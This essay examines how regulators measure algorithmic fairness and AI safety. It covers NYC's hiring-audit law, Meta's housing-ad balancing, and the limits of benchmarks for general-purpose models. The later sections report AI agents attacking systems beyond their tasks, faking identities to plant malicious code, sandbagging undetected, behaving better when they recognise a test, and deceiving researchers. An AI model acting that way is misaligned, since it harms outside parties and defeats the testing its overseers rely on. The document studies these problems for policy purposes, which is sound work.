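Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage, but this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the city did not adopt 0.8 or any other ratio as a pass mark. Local Law 144 is therefore a disclosure rule built around a performance measure. An employer whose tool scored 0.6 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination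 law would still apply.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. The published ratio of 1 would be accurate, but readers could learn little from it about who gets the job.

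### Employers decided whether the law covered them

Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the law's first six months. In a separate study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. These included audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software scores or selects people, so that figure overstates how many should have published an audit.

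Nobody can say how many employers should have published an audit, because employers judge for themselves whether the law applies. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools. The final version covered only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can conclude that the tool is exempt, and does not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, that its tool was exempt or that it had no tool.

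This discretion also makes the published numbers hard to interpret. An employer that privately calculates a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason to decide that its tool is exempt, since publishing the figure could help a rejected candidate to sue. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 takes much less risk by publishing. Wright and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the 386 ratios in their sample were above 0.8, but the sample leaves out tools whose owners published nothing.

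The city did little to find them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's enforcement agency had found one. The agency relied mainly on complaints, which is a poor way to catch an employer that never tells candidates it is using a tool.

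Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm carries out the bias audits that the law requires, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The duty to report impact ratios remains, and *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* described it as current in November 2026.

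### What the published audits could show

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier study, in which 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8. The 13 distinct reports in that study had about 30 ratios each, so even a 4 per cent share of low ratios averages more than one per report. Some low ratios will also arise by chance in small groups. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from a comparison by sex alone.

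A bigger problem was that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 0.3 and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. On the worst assumption about applicants with missing data, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely to hold, 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would be 28 per cent.

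Employers could also rely on data that had little to do with their own hiring. The rules let an auditor pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit might include none of its own applicants. Where real data were too scarce, auditors could use test data, and some generated candidates' scores with a random-number function, which can check the auditor's calculations but not the hiring tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole decision, including the recruiter who sees the tool's score.

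Local Law 144 is therefore weak evidence about whether firms game a fairness metric, because most of its problems arose earlier, when employers decided whether to measure anything and which data to use.

### Meta's numerical targets

Meta could not decide for itself whether its housing ads were covered. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, and settled the case at once. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged, among other things, that Meta's software used characteristics such as race and sex to help decide which members of an advertiser's intended audience saw a housing ad. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

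Whenever Meta has space to show someone an advertisement, it runs an instant auction. An ad is more likely to win if the advertiser bids more, or if Meta's software predicts that the person will click on it. Those predictions can skew an ad's audience by race or sex even when the advertiser has asked to reach everybody. The new system compares the makeup of an ad's audience so far with that of the people eligible to see it, then raises or lowers the ad's bids to bring the two closer together.

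"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. For each group *g*, let *e* be its share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads those people normally see, and let *d* be its share of the times this ad was shown. Then

variance = ½ × Σ |*e*₍g₎ − *d*₍g₎|.

If men and women each make up half the eligible audience but women receive 60 per cent of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men. Users state their own sex, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

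The settlement required a minimum share of housing ads to stay within a variance of 10 per cent, and a smaller share to stay within 5 per cent. The minimum rose in stages during 2023. These are the figures for ads shown more than 1,000 times:

| Limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Reported, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% of ads | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
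| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

This rule is fully performance-based. It set a requirement, a criterion and a test, and left the design of the system to Meta, subject to the Department's approval.

### What the outside reviewer could check

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, with the Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) confirmed that Meta had met its first targets, and the firm's 2024 report of the same name confirmed the latest figures in the table. Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly in both reports.

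Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so it could check the arithmetic but not whether Meta had counted the showings correctly. Guidehouse also tested parts of Meta's software on invented users, which was a more independent check. In that test, the random noise that Meta adds to protect users' privacy raised the average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent, making the invented ads look less balanced than they were. In June 2024 Guidehouse reported that Meta had left some housing ads out of its calculation because advertisers had tagged them with a second category, such as employment. Guidehouse added them back, and Meta still met every target.

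### Better balance, but fewer people reached

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system without special access to Meta's data, by buying ads (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They ran 36 pairs of ads for things such as golf, hair products and university courses. The ads in each pair were identical and had the same $20 budget, but the researchers labelled one as a housing ad, which switched the system on.

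The system did what the settlement required. In the 18 pairs that tested for racial balance, the ordinary ad always had a variance above 10 per cent, while the ad labelled as housing was always below 10 per cent and usually below 5. By sex, most ads were already within 5 per cent without the system. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible audience partly from the system's own results, which could make the system look better than it was, but their estimate closely matched the make-up of the accounts they had targeted.

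On average, ads that used the system also reached 9.8 per cent fewer people and cost 12 per cent more per thousand people reached. In four of the six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people saw it in both of the groups being compared. Philosophers call this "levelling down", because it makes groups more equal without making anybody better off.

Whether a disadvantaged group gains depends on how unbalanced the ad's audience was at the start. Suppose a housing ad would normally reach 1,000 people, 300 of them Black, although Black users make up 42 per cent of those eligible. If the system corrects the balance but cuts total reach by 10 per cent, the ad reaches 900 people, 378 of them Black, which is 26 per cent more Black users than before. But if the ad would have reached 400 Black users without the correction, the same change means that fewer Black users and fewer other users see it.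 In that case the variance was only 2 per cent before the correction, so the ad already met the stricter limit.

The settlement had other gaps that Meta could have exploited. It counted showings, not people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have scored as perfectly balanced. It also counted every ad equally. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of all showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the 10 per cent limit on race for the smaller 81 per cent of ads while leaving most showings uncorrected. They say the terms allowed this but do not show that Meta did it.

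### Teaching to the test, a trade-off or a success?

Meta's system looks more like tunnel vision than teaching to the test. The targets covered how evenly Meta distributed housing ads but not how many people the ads reached. There was no separate laboratory test to design for, because the measure covered real ads as people saw them, and outsiders found a real improvement in balance.

Imana and colleagues found that much of the loss of reach was avoidable. Some loss might be acceptable in return for less discrimination, since it usually costs more to reach people whom other advertisers also want. But when the researchers split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they reached more people in each group, at a lower cost, than the same budget did under Meta's system in the vast majority of comparisons. Most advertisers could not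 do this themselves, because they do not know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them. Explicitly dividing a housing budget by race might raise its own legal objections. A simpler improvement would be to keep the existing targets and add a minimum for the number of people reached.

Meta presents the system as a success. Its civil rights chief, Roy Austin Jr, said in a statement quoted in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* that it would advance the "equitable distribution of ads" and that Meta would extend it to employment and credit. The extension seems to have been much weaker than the original. Black users received 43 to 44 per cent of showings when the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 55 to 60 per cent when they labelled it as employment or credit, and 60 to 65 per cent with no label. This is what one would expect if Meta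 tried harder where a court could enforce a number, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one ad tested on three audiences.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The Department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, dates from January 2025 and lists no review of any period after August 2024, so it doesn't show whether Meta kept meeting its targets in the last two years of the settlement or whether it still runs the system.

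### Why people disagree about the right measure

The impact ratio and Meta's variance both compare what each group receives. Critics of such measures prefer to compare how often a system makes mistakes about members of each group, and the two approaches can conflict.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women could do it well, perhaps because fewer women had the chance to train. A perfect test would select exactly those 80 people. Its impact ratio would be 0.6, so it would fail the four-fifths rule despite making no mistakes. An employer could reach 0.8 in two simple ways.

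| Policy | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone who is qualified | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | None |
| Select ten more women | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 10 unqualified women selected |
| Select 13 fewer men | 37 | 30 | 0.81 | 13 qualified men rejected |

This seems to favour counting mistakes, but that requires knowing who is qualified, which employers usually judge from past performance reviews. If managers have underrated women, a tool that copies their judgement will appear to make few mistakes, but the impact ratio will still show the gap in selection rates. A low ratio is probably best used as a reason to investigate, which is how the federal agencies describe their rule of thumb.

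Measures of mistakes also conflict with one another. Suppose a less perfect test selects 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It selects 40 of 50 qualified men and 10 of 50 unqualified men, so 80 per cent of the men it selects can do the job. It selects 24 of 30 qualified women and 14 of 70 unqualified women, so only 63 per cent of the women it selects can. The test treats equally qualified men and women alike, but its selections are less reliable for women. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved in 2016 that such conflicts are unavoidable when the test is imperfect and the share of qualified people differs between groups. A regulator that writes one measure into a rule therefore puts preventing one kind of unfairness ahead of preventing others, even if it doesn't intend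 to.

### Which measures can a regulator enforce?

A regulator might also prefer a measure that firms cannot easily get around. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically which measures have this property. It assumes that a regulator can see only a limited sample of a system's results, while the firm knows how good the system is. The aim is for all firms that meet the requirement, and no others, to enter the market.

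The regulator deters firms with bad systems from applying by selling licences whose value depends on the test results. Suppose a licence costs $1 million and a firm that passes the test can earn $20 million. If a system that doesn't meet the requirement has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, its owner expects to earn at most $1 million, which is no more than the fee, so applying isn't worthwhile. A firm with a good system and a 60 per cent chance of passing expects to earn $12 million, so it applies. The test can make mistakes and still separate the two firms, as long as the chance of passing by luck is no greater than the fee divided by the earnings from passing.

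This fails if a firm can combine two bad systems into one that counts as good. Suppose a rule requires at least 70 per cent accuracy for whichever group a system serves worst. System A is much better for men, system B is much better for women, and neither meets the requirement. If the firm flips a coin for each applicant to decide which system to use, the combination could meet it.

| System | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Worst group | Average |
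|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Coin flip between A and B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Two tools that each fail the four-fifths rule can pass it together if a coin flip decides which one assesses each applicant. If one tool selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, and the other does the reverse, each has an impact ratio of 0.6, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Flipping a coin for each applicant selects, on average, 40 per cent of each group, which gives a ratio of 1.

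No licence can solve this, because a firm that flips a coin between A and B always expects to earn the average of what A and B would earn. If that average is more than the fee, then A or B alone must also earn more than the fee. The regulator therefore cannot let the coin flip in without also letting in at least one system that breaks the rule. Singh and colleagues prove that a workable scheme exists if and only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails and, as a technical condition, the set of failing results includes its own boundary.

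A minimum average meets them. If the rule required average accuracy of 80 per cent across the two groups, A, B and the coin flip would all fail, because the average of two numbers below 80 is also below 80. But a system with 95 per cent accuracy for men and 65 per cent for women would pass, which is what a worst-group rule is meant to prevent. A regulator could give more weight to the group it is worried about, but it would have to know in advance which group that was. Checklists also cause trouble, because two requirements that are enforceable separately may not be enforceable together. A firm can mix a system that fails only the first requirement with one that fails only the second.

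A rule could ban the mixtures too, but that would shut out an honest firm whose single system is 75 per cent accurate for both groups, because its results look exactly like those of the coin flip. Asking a system the same question twice might expose some coin flips, but a firm could avoid detection by always assigning the same applicant to the same system.

Whether the coin flip counts as gaming is debatable. Men and women each get 75 per cent accuracy, as the worst-group rule required, and women are better off than if the firm used only system A. But the firm has passed without improving either system, and an applicant's result may depend on luck. A regulator who cares only about each group's average treatment could reasonably accept the coin flip.

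The paper's experiments are small. In one, the researchers banned three specific patterns of results. An equal mixture of the three passed a regulator's checks for each pattern separately, but failed when the regulator also banned mixtures. In another, they compared two systems for telling water birds from land birds in photographs, one of which often relied on the background instead of the bird. Under a licence that cost 15 units and paid at most 250, the better system eventually earned the maximum, while the other never earned back its fee.

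The result also depends on the strong assumptions that firms respond to expected profit and that the regulator can tie their earnings to a fair sample of results. Neither New York City nor the Justice Department had such a scheme. Meta's reviewer relied on totals that Meta supplied, and New York's employers could often choose the data for their audits or decide that they did not need an audit.

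## Can tests show that a general-purpose AI model is safe?

A hiring tool does one job, so a regulator with honest data can judge it by counting whom it selects. The same general-purpose model may screen job applicants and run somebody's email account. Developers test these models extensively and publish many of the results in reports called system cards. But a model can pass these tests and still be unsafe, for several reasons.

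### More uses than anyone can test

Suppose a developer wanted to check a model in 50 occupations and 40 languages, with 200 combinations of other software. That makes 400,000 situations. By the rule of three, showing that the model fails no more than once in a thousand uses would take 3,000 trials without a failure in each situation, or 1.2 billion in all. In practice, developers test a small sample of situations and assume that the model behaves similarly in the rest.

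In the summer of 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Difficult problems from a computer-security benchmark had led to the attack. OpenAI then built a test from some of the benchmark's hardest problems, in which an agent could get the answer by breaking into a system it had no permission to touch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

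The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated security problems in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the problem in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get developers to accept it. When the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The test that found no misconduct also measured whether Astra would stay within its task, and OpenAI accepts that this result is limited evidence about other tasks.

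### Leaked questions and hand-picked scores

The text that models learn from may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has seen a question may remember the answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it would do on a new question. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) lists contamination among five weaknesses of benchmarks. It can happen by accident, and OpenAI disclosed in its report on GPT-4 that this had happened with several benchmarks.

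In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for contamination in a popular programming benchmark. They gave models the description of a bug and asked which file contained it, without showing them any of the code. The best result was 76 per cent on projects in the benchmark and 53 per cent on projects outside it. Memorisation is the most likely reason for much of the gap, although some projects may have more predictable file names.

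A developer can also raise its score by choosing which version to enter. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That version ranked second. The version Meta released to the public was different and ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Shivalika Singh and other researchers reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release.

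Trying many versions raises the top score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each received a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, so this was closer to teaching to the test than to fraud. But anyone who chose the public model because of the ranking got a different model from the one ranked.

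### Right once, but not every time

Even a fair score on new questions can hide inconsistent answers. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total.

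| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The last column is the single-try score raised to the sixteenth power. The models did much better than those figures because their errors clustered on particular questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 errors. A tester who repeats one question many times may therefore miss a fault that a slight rewording would expose.

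The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. Perfect consistency is also a harsh standard. Four people attempted the original question in each group, and all four were right on only 63 per cent of these questions.

Consistency matters more for safety than for most everyday tasks because an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9 per cent of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether instructions hidden in material such as web pages could make an agent misbehave. When attackers had up to 15 attempts per task, they succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

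### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

When a test looks for a dangerous ability, a low score is reassuring, but a tester can get one by using the model badly. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users can often choose how much the model reasons. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8 per cent of Kelly and colleagues' groups with its reasoning at the minimum setting, and in 44.7 per cent at a high setting.

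If the setting made as much difference on a test of hazardous laboratory work, a model could exceed its developer's own limit at one setting but not at the other. A rule based on such a test has to specify how much effort, time and software the testers must give the model. Even then, somebody may later find a way to make the model perform better than it did in the test.

A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it can. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to do this, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This makes a low score on a test of dangerous abilities less reassuring, though it does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted.

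### When a model recognises the test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of models being tested and 333 of models in real use, and asked which were tests. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

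A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In a separate assessment, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read Astra's reasoning in six test environments. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of runs at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. It rarely misbehaved, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because the model mentioned the tests so often.

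How much this matters depends on what a model does differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that it misbehaves in a share *m* of all test runs, recognises the test in a share *a* of them, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Its rate of misconduct in the remaining runs is then

*m* / (1 − *a*).

If *m* is 0.2 per cent and the model recognises half the tests, the rate in the other half is 0.4 per cent, which is still low. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, the rate in the remaining 1 per cent is 20 per cent. Awareness of being tested that does not appear in a model's reasoning may therefore be a bigger problem than awareness that does. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5 model does not always put this awareness into words.

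### Does recognition change what a model does?

The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it so. In November 2026 a blogger gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that this line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. For the older Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The blogger calls the result very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the figures come from one task.

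*Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar effect in a task about betting and donations, where a note saying that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias of almost every model. The paper concludes that the bias measured without the note was probably close to the models' normal behaviour, because the note should have made no difference if they had already silently treated the task as a test. The same reasoning suggests that Fable 5.2 did not treat most of its unlabelled runs as tests.

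OpenAI instead excluded runs in which a model appeared to suspect a test. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, with either Astra or the older GPT-5.6 Sol taking the final turn. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misconduct by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53 per cent. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model showed such signs, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Suspicion that the models expressed in their reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, though suspicion they did not express still might.

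A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, because it may conclude that nothing real is at stake. Astra often considered whether the British security problems were simulated, and was sometimes right. The Institute does not yet know how far this influenced Astra's attacks, but it notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their tasks.

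### What changes after release

People use a model through a product, and a company can change the product without changing the model. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work in which they could make mistakes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm of this kind in 18.8 per cent of tasks. When OpenAI added instructions to ask the user before taking important steps, the figure fell to 8 per cent. For the newer Astra, the instructions reduced it only from 3.4 to 3 per cent. A business that builds its own product on GPT-5.6 Sol without such instructions could get the higher rate.

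A company may also replace the model itself. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Customers who had tested the old model would have had to run their tests again to know whether the results still held.

### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) draws on Goodhart's law to argue that these failures have a common cause. Benchmarks influence which models developers build and sell, so developers and models adapt to them, and the scores gradually lose their meaning. A better benchmark helps only until developers and models adapt to that one too. The paper therefore recommends that regulators keep checking whether their tests still measure what they are supposed to, and that they investigate sudden jumps in scores.

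They think the trap is worse for AI than for schools or carmakers because nobody has to study the test and design a response to it. They say benchmark results feed directly into what the model learns to do, and that it adapts while the evaluation is still going on. This overstates how quickly models adapt. Running a benchmark does not normally change a model's parameters. For results to shape the model, the developer has to decide to train it on similar tasks or choose between versions by their scores. But a finished model can recognise a test and behave differently within a single run without being retrained, as Fable 5.2 apparently did.

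Astra's results are consistent with the trap but don't prove it. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, was not encouraged when several kinds of misconduct fell from high rates to almost zero between two models. Transformer quotes his concern that OpenAI was playing "whack-a-mole" with particular problems instead of fixing the underlying tendency. OpenAI replies that it did not build training exercises to match the planted-shortcut test, and that it wrote some other tests only after Astra had finished training. In one of these later tests, the share of runs in which the model tried to get round a warning fell from 64 per cent to 19 per cent. That suggests some general improvement, but the attacks in the British simulation show that it was limited.

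### How far the Volkswagen comparison goes

Gasser and colleagues compare AI testing with Volkswagen's emissions software in two ways. A developer could deliberately build a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen did with its cars. A model could also develop this behavior without anyone intending it. If most of the training exercises that reward good conduct look like tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly when a task looks like a test.

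Unintended adaptation is harder to prove. A trained model has no line of code like the one that exposed Volkswagen, so investigators would have to compare its behaviour with and without signs of a test, or study its internal workings. The High Court's definition of a defeat device would also be hard to meet because it requires intent. The ICCT's broader definition would suit AI better because it does not require intent.

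A developer whose model has learned to recognise tests may also be less at fault than Volkswagen's managers, who could have obeyed the law by not installing the software. The developer may not know that the model has learned this, and cannot yet reliably prevent it. Treating that as fraud would be unfair, but a developer is much more to blame if it never checks, or if it finds that recognising tests greatly changes the model's behaviour and advertises the test results anyway.

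A fine for deliberate cheating would give a developer no reason to look for a fault that nobody intended. Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on checks that reduce the chance of releasing a model with this fault from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If the regulator catches every faulty model and fines the developer regardless of intent, any fine above about $33 million makes the checks worthwhile. If it fines only deliberate cheating, the developer saves $5 million by skipping the checks.

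Fining developers regardless of intent could also backfire. Much of what outsiders know about evaluation awareness comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish. If high figures led to fines, companies might stop measuring, or train their models to stop mentioning tests that they can still recognise just as well. A regulator would do better to require the measurement and base any penalty on how differently the model behaves when it recognises a test.

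### Can benchmarks support regulation at all?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators cannot rely on benchmarks to show that a model is safe. It contrasts benchmarks with car crash tests. Engineers understand the forces in a collision, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 60. Nobody understands the causes of a language model's answers well enough to make a similar inference from one request to another.

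A model's score on a safety test can depend on how the instructions are worded. In one study, researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and worded the surrounding instructions in 20 ways, without changing the requests themselves. They gave these to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by 20. Even a change in capitalization could turn a refusal into dangerous advice.

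This is good evidence against certifying a model based on one wording. But a tester could use all 20 wordings and report the worst score as well as the average. Some of the variation is also due to chance. The highest and lowest of 20 scores would differ somewhat even if wording had no effect, and only about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and anyone could download them, so the effect may differ in size in the largest commercial models.

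Regulators also don't always need to know why something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Trials can justify approving a drug if the trial patients are similar enough to the people who will take it. The same is true of an AI system with one stated use, such as the system that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs. The argument in *Beyond Benchmarks* is much stronger for general-purpose models, because no sample of tasks resembles everything people will do with them.

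For high-risk uses, Stanovsky and colleagues want a person to oversee the system and auditors to examine its real outputs. This remedy still depends on measurement, because somebody would have to choose which outputs to check and decide what counts as a failure. Examining real outputs would avoid the differences between test and use, but it would find some of the harm only after it had happened.

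### The model that OpenAI did not release

Failing a safety test can be informative even if passing it would prove little. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

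The decision was probably expensive for OpenAI, which had expected a major improvement in work without human help. The case also suggests that tests can be useful despite evaluation awareness, because this model misbehaved in them anyway. Bad results are usually more credible than good ones when the developer and the model may both have incentives to produce good ones. The main exception is a model that misbehaves only because it has recognised a simulation.

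But OpenAI set the standard itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that a private firm should not be the one to make it. Another company might have released the same model despite the same test results. Worrying evidence also does not always stop a release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 even though, in their *System Card* (2026), it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

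Repeated attempts can also weaken a test. If an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, a developer that tests five unsafe versions has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by November, passed by luck, but a regulator would need to know how many earlier versions had failed.

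### Private questions and outside testers

The simplest defence against leaks is to keep test questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest. Testers can also write new questions regularly, and Gasser and colleagues propose giving every major evaluation an expiry date. But to test a commercial model, an outsider usually has to send the questions to its developer's computers, so keeping them private also depends on how the developer handles them. Private questions also don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, even if it hasn't seen the questions before.

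More realistic tests can help with that. OpenAI's replay began with real conversations and used another model to imitate the software that Astra was working with. OpenAI then asked a model to tell each replay from the original, and the model mistook the replay for the original 42.6 per cent of the time. If the imitation were perfect, the model would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. But replays can only repeat the kinds of work people have already given a model, so they are weakest as tests of new abilities.

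Outside testers bring different ideas about what to look for, and have less reason than the developer to want a good result. The British simulation found attacks that OpenAI's planted-shortcut test had not. But what testers can find depends on the access they get. Apollo had three days with Astra, and had high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read for only two of them. Some contracts forbid testing altogether. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly bought an AI system under a licence banning any "test or review" of it. The clause was removed in last-minute negotiations.

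### Looking inside the model

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, researchers can look for signs in the numbers it computes while it works. Anthropic uses an automated investigator to read these internal signals and a judge to score whether awareness of the test influenced a real choice. The judge found such influence in 43 per cent of the audited conversations for Mythos 5.2, which is built on the same model as Fable 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

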